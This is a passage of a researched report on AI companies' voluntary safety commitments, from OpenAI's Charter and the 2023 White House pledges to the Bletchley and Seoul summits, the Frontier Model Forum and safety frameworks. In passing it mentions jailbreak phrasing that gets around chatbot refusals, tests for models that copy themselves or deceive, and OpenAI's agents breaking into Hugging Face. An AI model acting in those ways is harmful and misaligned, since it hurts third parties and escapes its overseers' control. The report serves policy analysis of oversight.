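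The Charter gained some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission alongside profit. To avoid an objection from the state, OpenAI agreed to the conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). One condition requires the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." Not For Private Gain takes this to mean that OpenAI must adopt the Charter as its principles. That is a fair reading of the purpose, but the sentence clearly requires only publication. A San Francisco court could order OpenAI to put the Charter back on its website, but would find it much harder to order the company to help a particular rival, because the Charter leaves the details to agreements that nobody has written.

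Another condition, which might matter more, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If standing aside for a safer rival counts as a safety issue, the directors could not refuse to do so merely because investors would lose money. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security."

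No public record shows that anyone had invoked the clause by early December 2026. It was still on OpenAI's website in September, and *Not For Private Gain* found little indication of how the company regarded it. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, which OpenAI published in April. He expected only that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Companies can collaborate in that way and remain competitors. Euronews (2026) also noticed a change of emphasis. The 2018 document referred to building AGI safely and to a "fiduciary duty" to humanity, whereas the new one gave society a larger part in adapting to each advance. Altman promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not say whether the old clause still stood.

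*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the corporate structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three eventually resolve such conflicts "in favor of financial interest." Google's reversal fits that conclusion well. OpenAI's clause is weaker evidence because no one has tested it. Corporate structure did make a small difference, since OpenAI would have to answer to California if it took down the Charter, while Google could delete its list at any time.

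### The 2022 practices for language models

In June 2022, five months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI joined Cohere and the Israeli company AI21 Labs in publishing recommended practices for companies that offer language models. They advised providers to publish rules against uses such as spam and fraud, and to enforce those rules with measures such as content filters, limits on use, and approval of customers' applications before launch. They also advised providers to evaluate their models for harmful behaviour, document known weaknesses, and share what they learned about misuse.

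These promises were more modest than OpenAI's Charter and much easier to act on. The companies sold similar products and had seen how customers abused them. Anyone could check whether a provider had published its rules, but only the provider could see how well it enforced them. The practices covered the misuse of products already on sale and did not set a level of danger at which a company should withhold a model.

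They also asked companies to treat everyone who worked on language models with respect, including the people who review a model's output. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that a contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. The work ended before the three companies published their practices, so it did not violate those practices. But outsiders learned about it only because a journalist obtained documents and interviewed the workers.

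### What 84 sets of guidelines had in common

By 2019 companies, governments and professional bodies had published many sets of AI ethics principles. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich analysed 84 documents, including Google's principles and the Asilomar list. They coded each document for the values it invoked and grouped those values into eleven principles. None of the eleven appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

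| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | What different documents meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explaining a system's decisions, or disclosing how and why a company uses data |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Preventing bias, or giving people a way to appeal, or sharing the benefits of AI |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Preventing physical injury, or discrimination, or loss of privacy, or hacking |
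| Responsibility | 60 | Legal liability, or personal integrity, or a duty to report wrongdoing |
| Privacy | 47 | A right that the law should protect, or a matter of technical design |

The agreement was mostly on vocabulary. The documents that called for responsibility rarely defined it. Some assigned it to developers or designers, others to institutions or the whole industry, and some left open whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Agreement on five principles also did not settle what to do when two of them conflicted. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena give the example of a developer that wants larger and more varied data to reduce bias, while the people described in the data want more control over it. A company could cite the same guidelines to justify collecting the data for fairness or not collecting it for privacy.

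### The charge of ethics washing

Some critics thought this vagueness suited the companies. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines, and in April 2019 he accused industry of "ethics washing," or promoting debates about ethics to delay effective regulation. He had helped draft "red lines," uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, industry members and others objected to the term, and the published guidelines listed the uses only as "critical concerns."

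Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, compared AI ethics with medicine, which also relies on broad principles. Doctors share a duty to their patients, have long experience of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licences. AI developers had no comparable duty or professional discipline, a problem that would remain even if every company were sincere. On this view, the industry lacked an institution that could apply the principles to a particular case and punish someone for ignoring them, which the Partnership on AI was never set up to do.

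The reply to both is that general principles often have to come first, and that later commitments made these more specific. Some evidence supports this. The 2022 advice to document a model's weaknesses reappeared a year later in the White House commitments as a promise to report publicly on what models can and cannot do. The European guidelines also fed into the EU's AI Act, which bans some forms of social scoring. That ban gave legal force to one of Metzinger's red lines about six years after the group softened it.

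However, six years is a long time in AI, and the same history is consistent with the charge that the guidelines delayed legislation. Nobody can know whether Europe would have legislated sooner without them, or would have written a worse law. The US Congress passed no general law on AI safety in this period. The AI Act does not restrict autonomous weapons, Metzinger's other red line, because it exempts military systems.

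## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The list was longer than the practices for language models that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had published thirteen months earlier. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the step was valuable but had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)).

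In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. attack their own new models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and bring in outside experts to help;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum that they would set up or join;
3. guard the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems;
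5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a sound recording, image or video;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limitations and the results of safety tests;
7. do research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are specific. Under the third, for example, companies should limit access to model weights to staff who need them for their jobs. The first lists the dangers to look for, including help with biological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, and a model's ability to copy itself. The eighth resembles a business plan more than a safety commitment. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology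 or hold the companies accountable.

### Which models the promises covered

Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the companies limited it to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." The White House's examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. These commitments therefore exempted every model then on sale, and OpenAI did not have to run any new tests on GPT-4.

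Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The July clause would have been nearly useless for most of them because it covered only models more advanced than the industry's best. Cohere's promise to test its models, for example, would never have applied if none of them overtook GPT-4. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more advanced than the company's own previous best, so a new Cohere model could be covered even if GPT-4 was still better.

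This was a clear improvement, but it left gaps. Neither version of the clause covers a small model trained on virology papers, however capable it is in virology, as long as it is weaker overall than the company's flagship. The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If the threshold was fixed on the day of signing, almost every serious model released since would exceed it. If it rose with each release, a company could launch a cheaper and slightly weaker model without having to test it or report on it.

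The September text also gave the companies more discretion. They would look for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case." This is reasonable for an image generator that can't write computer code, but a company that decides what is relevant before testing may miss an ability it didn't expect. The new text also made testing and information sharing subject to "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations." The exception for contracts is weak because companies write their own, so a company could avoid sharing a finding by signing a confidentiality agreement. The White House did not say whether the first seven companies had moved to the new wording.

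Apple joined in July 2024, after announcing its Apple Intelligence product. xAI was never publicly named as a signer, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had asked it to sign.

### Grading sixteen companies

The fullest check on the promises is the study by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, first posted in August 2025. They scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, with wording taken directly from the commitments. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

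The researchers excluded leaks, journalism, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of them scored every company separately, and the whole team then discussed the scores that differed. Before that discussion, the two had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though about half the scores would match if both researchers had assigned them by coin toss. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, probably correctly. A company can easily argue that it kept a promise when two careful researchers with the same documents can't agree on whether it did.

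| Signed | Companies and scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, so its score is not quite comparable with the others.

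The first group did much better than the second, and the researchers suggest that its members' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports that explanation. The company signed on the first day but scored no better than Adobe or Stability AI, which signed in September. The other six early signers averaged 74%, and they were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. All six are either very large technology companies or leading developers of frontier models. Size and line of business probably explain more of the gap than the date of signing.

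The averages for each commitment varied even more widely.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | Where companies gained or lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | Companies that made neither could still get full marks |
| Reporting on new models | 7 | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
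| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed dangers |
| Helping with society's problems | 3 | 35% | Nobody earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
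| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The red-teaming result is more worrying than the overall average suggests. Red-teaming, or testing for dangers, was the first commitment on the list and the main reason for having the list. About 17 months after the first companies signed, only two of the 16 had published evidence of testing for every danger they had agreed to look for.

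The very high score for marking AI-made content means less than it seems to. Anthropic got all four points because it made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Without those four indicators, its overall score would fall from 80% to 77%. Inflection also got full marks, but a few weeks after the study's cutoff it admitted in e-mails to the Brennan Center (2025) that it did "not yet have a formal watermarking system in place." The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, had asked the signers about their progress. Among the eight companies that made audio or image models, the average was still about 84%. Most of them already belonged to an industry coalition on marking AI-made content.

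### The dispute over Palantir's weights

The paper gives the score for protecting weights as both 17% and 22.9%, because Wang and colleagues score Palantir inconsistently. In the text, they list Palantir among the eleven companies with zero, but in their charts it has all three points. With those points, the 16 companies earned 11 out of a possible 48, or 22.9%. Without them, the companies earned eight, or 17%. Only the lower figure fits the rest of the text, where the researchers write that no company got full marks.

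Palantir mostly helps customers use other companies' models, and it told the Brennan Center that it had "limited exposure" to the problem of protecting unreleased weights. At some stage the researchers may have given it the points for this commitment by default, as they did for companies with no images to watermark. Awarding or withholding the points is defensible, but awarding them raises Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%.

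It also accounts for most of the small differences between the averages in different versions of the paper. The preprint's abstract gives 53%, the conference paper 54% and the conference's web page 52%. The 16 scores listed in the text average 52.5%, while those in the charts, which are higher for Palantir and Scale AI, average 53.3%. The September group's average is 44.6% using the chart scores and about 43% using the scores in the text. These differences don't change the main findings.

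OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on protecting model weights, with two points each out of three. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of a company's security would help thieves. But each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk. Meta scored zero, though it has released the weights of many of its models, and the commitment covered only unreleased weights. A thief who took a model before Meta had finished testing it could still do harm.

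### From the wording to the score

The indicator on insider threats shows how the grading worked. The companies had promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program" consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Such a programme might detect a billing engineer copying large files from the servers that hold a model's weights. To grade this promise, Wang and colleagues asked only whether the company had published evidence of such a programme for its flagship model.

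The researchers found no evidence for Adobe, so it got zero. Amazon also got zero because they found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship family of models, even though a company of Amazon's size almost certainly watches for disloyal employees somewhere. Anthropic got the point because its safety framework indicated that it had an insider risk programme. That point made up half of Anthropic's score for model weight security and added just over three percentage points to its overall score.

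The researchers did not check whether Anthropic's programme was "robust" or whether it matched the protection that the company gave its other secrets, as the original promise required, and they could not have done so from public documents. Anthropic's point is evidence that it had described a programme, and Amazon's zero that it had not described one for Nova.

### What the scores can't tell

Inflection scored zero, though it may have taken some of the promised security measures. It told the Brennan Center that it encrypted its weights and let only staff who had passed extra background checks handle them. If that was true in 2024, Inflection deserved at least one of the three points it missed, but the only evidence is an e-mail from the company.

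According to the same e-mail, Inflection was still "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" eighteen months after promising to have outsiders test its models. The scope clause might excuse the company if it had released nothing more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals. But Inflection didn't make that argument, and the study's score of zero for outside testing looks fair.

The method could also be too generous. The researchers gave a company credit for one helpful step even when it was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers thought that encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation. They disclosed this rule and used it because the promise to protect children was too vague to support a stricter test.

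Some individual scores look wrong. The researchers gave Amazon zero for outside red-teaming, noting that they had found no relevant evidence. Yet they explained another of Amazon's zeros by saying that the company reported using "internal, and external red teaming mechanisms" but had not published the results. One more point would have raised Amazon's score from 67% to 70%, so an error like this has little effect on the ranking. It does suggest that a gap of three or four percentage points between two companies means little.

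All 30 indicators also count equally toward the overall score. Red-teaming and protecting model weights account for six of them, so a company could fail all six and still score 80%. Training students to use AI counts as much as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. The scores for individual commitments are much more useful than the total to readers who care mainly about catastrophic risks.

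Wang and colleagues' study does not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Palantir told the Brennan Center that it rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws through a programme it had started in 2019, four years before it signed. The researchers' automated searches covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023," so some of the evidence could predate the commitments by months. Measuring the commitments' effect would require comparing each company's conduct before and after it signed, and comparing signers with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues did neither and did not claim to. Their average of 53% measures how much companies had documented, and does not show that the White House got half of what it asked for.

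A year after the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* contacted the first seven companies to sign and found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also found shortcomings, though several interviewees valued the commitments as a quick and flexible first step.

### Three recommendations

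Wang and colleagues recommend that governments give each future commitment a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also think companies should be asked only for commitments that suit their business. Palantir, for example, would not have to promise to protect model weights, because it has none. Finally, they want companies to report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing, including whether they changed anything as a result of the commitments.

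The last recommendation is the most useful, because it would supply the evidence that the study lacked. It would also take little work. Anthropic already kept a web page that matched its pledges to its practices, and Wang and colleagues praised it as a model for other companies. But each company would still be writing its own report, which is a weakness because the researchers disagreed with some of the companies' claims about themselves. Salesforce, for instance, took credit for rewarding people who found security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

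The second recommendation has a precedent. In 2024, the Biden administration obtained a separate set of commitments on sexual images made without consent, and gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. Negotiating with each company takes longer, however, and speed was one of the attractions of the 2023 commitments.

### The executive order and its repeal

On the day it announced the commitments, the White House promised in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* to follow them with an executive order. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to give the government their red-teaming results and explain how they protected the model's weights.

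This made a small part of the first and third commitments legally binding, but only as a duty to report. A developer that truthfully told the government about its poor security would have complied. The threshold was very high for 2023, so the duty applied mainly to models that companies had not yet built.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could not revoke the commitments, because the companies had made them. A pledge can therefore outlast an executive order, but a pledge to the White House loses much of its force when officials there stop asking about it. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution had predicted to FedScoop that companies would feel less federal pressure to act in the public interest under Trump.

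The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so by their own terms the commitments should still apply. The text doesn't specify federal regulations, so a company might argue that California's SB 53 has replaced some of the commitments, but SB 53 doesn't cover watermarks or rewards for reporting flaws. A company could more easily point out that it had only stated an intention.

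### Who still stood by the promises

After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration and pointed to posts in which Altman had congratulated Trump. Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI, and IBM used its statement to argue against mandatory outside audits.

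The companies that answered most plainly had relatively little to lose. Inflection was no longer competing to build frontier models, Scale AI mainly supplied labelled data, and Nvidia earned its money from chips. By clearly saying yes, OpenAI or Anthropic would have accepted limits on their main products while a new president was promising to repeal Biden's policies. Their caution is understandable, but a company's hesitation to repeat a promise is a reason not to rely on it.

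Some of the larger companies were more forthcoming in January 2025. Three days before the inauguration, Google sent the Brennan Center a list of its actions under each of the eight headings. Amazon replied on 28 January, eight days after the repeal, that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments." Amazon's reply is the better evidence because the administration that had secured the commitments was out of office, and Amazon no longer had a reason to please it.

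No signer appears to have announced its withdrawal. Anthropic's web page does not make clear whether the company still stands by the commitments. An older copy, headed November 2024, lists them among its pledges. In July 2026 the page linked many practices that match the 2023 promises, such as rewards for reporting flaws and published results of safety tests, to other pledges, including those from the 2024 Seoul summit. The older copy linked them in much the same way, so this does not suggest that Anthropic had dropped the 2023 promises. For the most part the companies have neither renewed nor renounced the commitments.

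### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI carried out one part of the second commitment within days. On 26 July 2023, five days after promising to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information, they launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Forum publishes technical reports, including some on how to put safety frameworks into practice. Its founders and philanthropic partners also created a fund for independent safety research, which began with $10 million, according to Google's e-mail to the Brennan Center. The money, a tiny sum for the companies involved, gives outside researchers a chance to develop tests that the companies might not.

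Under the 2023 text, such a forum could share information about new abilities in frontier models, emerging risks, and attempts to get around safeguards. Suppose one company discovers that phrasing questions a certain way makes its chatbot explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium. The same phrasing may well work on its competitors' chatbots, and a private warning would let them fix the problem before the method spread. Publishing the warning would help people who want to misuse the chatbots, which is a good argument for keeping the membership closed.

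Antitrust law limits what else the members can discuss. They can fairly safely talk about a new form of attack, but discussing when each company plans to release its next model would look like collusion. Ee and O'Brien thought that the White House's endorsement might ease companies' fears about sharing safety information. But the endorsement didn't exempt companies from antitrust law, and the administration that gave it has since left office.

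Outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for sharing information largely because the companies belonged to the Forum, so membership directly raised their scores, though by no more than two points out of 30. That is about seven percentage points, while the gap between members and the other companies was almost 34. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with a broader range of outside organisations. If those include independent evaluators, outsiders may be better able to judge how useful the exchange is.

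The Forum doesn't enforce rules on its members, so it is neither a regulator nor a self-regulatory organisation in the full sense. It can recommend a way of testing for biological risks, but it can't inspect a member's laboratory to check whether the member ran the test, or fine a member that didn't. Members can also leave if they find the recommendations inconvenient.

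## The Bletchley and Seoul summit commitments

In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies agreed to test their own models with help from outside experts. The British government wanted a government body to test them too. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute to examine the next generation of models. At a second summit in Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release any model they could not keep within those limits.

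### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between companies and like-minded governments to test new models together before release. The UK government (2023) called it a "ground-breaking plan" in a press release.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement summarizing the meeting for the hosts, is much weaker. It records that participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing, and that they thought someone should rigorously assess new models before and after release. No company promised to hand over a particular model, or to do so by a particular time. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested models developed "within their countries," which gave the British institute little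 claim on models that American companies train in the United States.

The statement names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, along with ten countries and the European Union. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but was not part of the testing statement.

Sunak also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models." This is the closest thing to a promise of access, but it comes from his speech, not from anything the companies published.

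### Access in practice

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute their models to test before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded the following month. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee asked the government to name any developer that had refused access, and said that refusing would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. The committee was right to call the agreement "reported", because a company that refused access would have broken the agreement Sunak described but could have denied breaking the one in the chair's statement.

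The government did not name anyone. It replied that many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive, according to Whittaker in *Governance of AI*. But access had improved by then. In late 2024 the British institute and its new American counterpart published joint results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By October 2025 the British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). That total includes tests after release, so it does not show how often companies kept to the Bletchley understanding.

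Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, was asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government "does not give a running commentary" on access. But in July he said at a hearing in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that the institute had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access before release.

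Committee member Charlie Maynard doubted that the tests were thorough. He said that the institute had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and that it had obtained only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was compressed. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. When Maynard asked whether Britain could stop a release, Narayan conceded, "We cannot stop those models."

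Narayan argued that the arrangement should stay voluntary because it works. He knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained early access by law, whereas Britain had obtained it by hiring people whose tests the companies valued. The results partly support him, but the access also depends on Washington. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing an October *Telegraph* report, says the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, then reversed the decision. Britain's expertise had not changed in the meantime. The government had told MPs in January 2025 that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, but in July 2026 Narayan would say only that he did not rule it out. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the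 Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked him in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The American agreements are more formal but also voluntary. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, and that the new ones provide for tests before release. Meta and Amazon, which were both at Bletchley, were not among the five companies.

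Outsiders can't easily tell what these agreements now require. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, nobody outside the process can check whether a company has followed the framework. The centre's independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, which by November had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

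### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed written commitments at Seoul on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in Abu Dhabi, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined by 7 February 2025.

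AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The signers agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In it, each company would:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
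- describe what it would do if a model reached one of them.

The companies promised that, "in the extreme," they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This was the most important new promise because the 2023 commitments had not tied release decisions to test results.

They also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that closely follows the eight White House commitments, from red-teaming to research on society's problems. This extended the 2023 promises to companies such as xAI and Mistral, which had never publicly signed them.

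The signers kept considerable discretion, though. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate," and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. It can change its approach later if it publishes its reasons, and it can withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosure would do disproportionate harm. It must explain how, "if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its models, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

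The definition of frontier AI is another weak point. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models." Read literally, this exempts a model slightly behind the leaders, even if it could help someone make a weapon. A company such as Inflection, which had stopped competing to build the most advanced models by then, could argue that it had nothing to write a framework about, even though it had voluntarily promised to publish one.

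Governments set themselves a similar task. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) reports that 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, with proposals due before the Paris summit. That summit ended without any proposals, so companies were left to choose their own limits, with no common standard to compare them against.

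### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's plan for finding dangerous abilities in its models and responding to them. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by that December. A fairly complete one works like this:

1. The company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.
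2. It sets a capability threshold for each danger. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
3. It tests the model, usually before release and sometimes during training and after release too. The testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer, and a user may find a way around the refusal.
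4. If the model is near a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some make the model weights harder to steal, and others stop customers from using the dangerous ability.
5. If the safeguards are inadequate, the company holds back the release or stops development. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its "High" level, and during development at the more dangerous "Critical" level.
6. A board, an internal committee or an outsider checks that the company has followed the plan, and the company revises it over time.

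A company has the most discretion in the second step. Suppose OpenAI asks fifty novices to plan the production of a known toxin with the model's help, and fifty others to do it with tools available in 2021. Twelve people in the first group produce a workable plan, against four in the second. The model has clearly helped, but OpenAI's definition doesn't quantify "meaningful," so its staff would have to decide whether eight extra successes are enough while a finished product is waiting for release.

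METR notes that Magic and xAI rely more heavily on benchmark scores. Scores are harder to dispute, and outsiders can sometimes repeat the tests. But a high score on biology questions is only indirect evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

### Who published a framework, and what was in it

A company could break its Seoul commitment by publishing no framework, by publishing one without the promised contents, or by not following the one it published. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a framework exists and, with some effort, whether it contains what was promised, but they can hardly check at all whether the company follows it.

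Twelve of the twenty signers had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR places IBM and Samsung between the two groups. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The twelve included every American company then competing at the frontier, so the result is better than the count suggests. But they did not include any of the three Chinese signers or Mistral, the leading French developer, although France hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

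METR also recorded which elements each framework contained. Three of these correspond closely to the core of the Seoul promise:

| Companies | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
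| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the twenty signers had published a framework with all three. Cohere's framework, for example, deals mainly with malware, illegal discrimination and similar harms, which may suit a company that sells models to businesses but isn't what Cohere agreed to write. The test is slightly strict, because signers could define thresholds by other measures, such as estimates of risk.

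METR's table shows only whether an element is present. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to judge quality. It compared the first sixteen signers' policies with each part of the Seoul promise and, where it had evidence, considered how the companies had carried out those policies. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that Anthropic had earned the highest grade, a B-, and that six companies had received an F (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

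The grades are one small group's opinion, and a different grader or method might have produced better ones. Meta was among the ten companies that fell short in The Midas Project's assessment, yet METR later found all nine of the elements it looked for in Meta's framework. Both findings can be right, because a framework can include an element and still promise little. For example, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable." Since Meta decides what is commercially practicable, it could drop an expensive protection without breaking its promise.

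Google added a different condition in February 2025, saying that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." This describes a prisoner's dilemma, and Google has a point that one company's restraint does less good if its rivals show none. But the Seoul signers had not made their promises conditional on one another's conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI also revised their frameworks after Seoul, as the Seoul text allows.

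### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published a framework with thresholds and conditions for halting, so the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about whether Google had followed through. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental" and its most intelligent yet. It did not publish a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. Within days it made the model available to free Gemini users.

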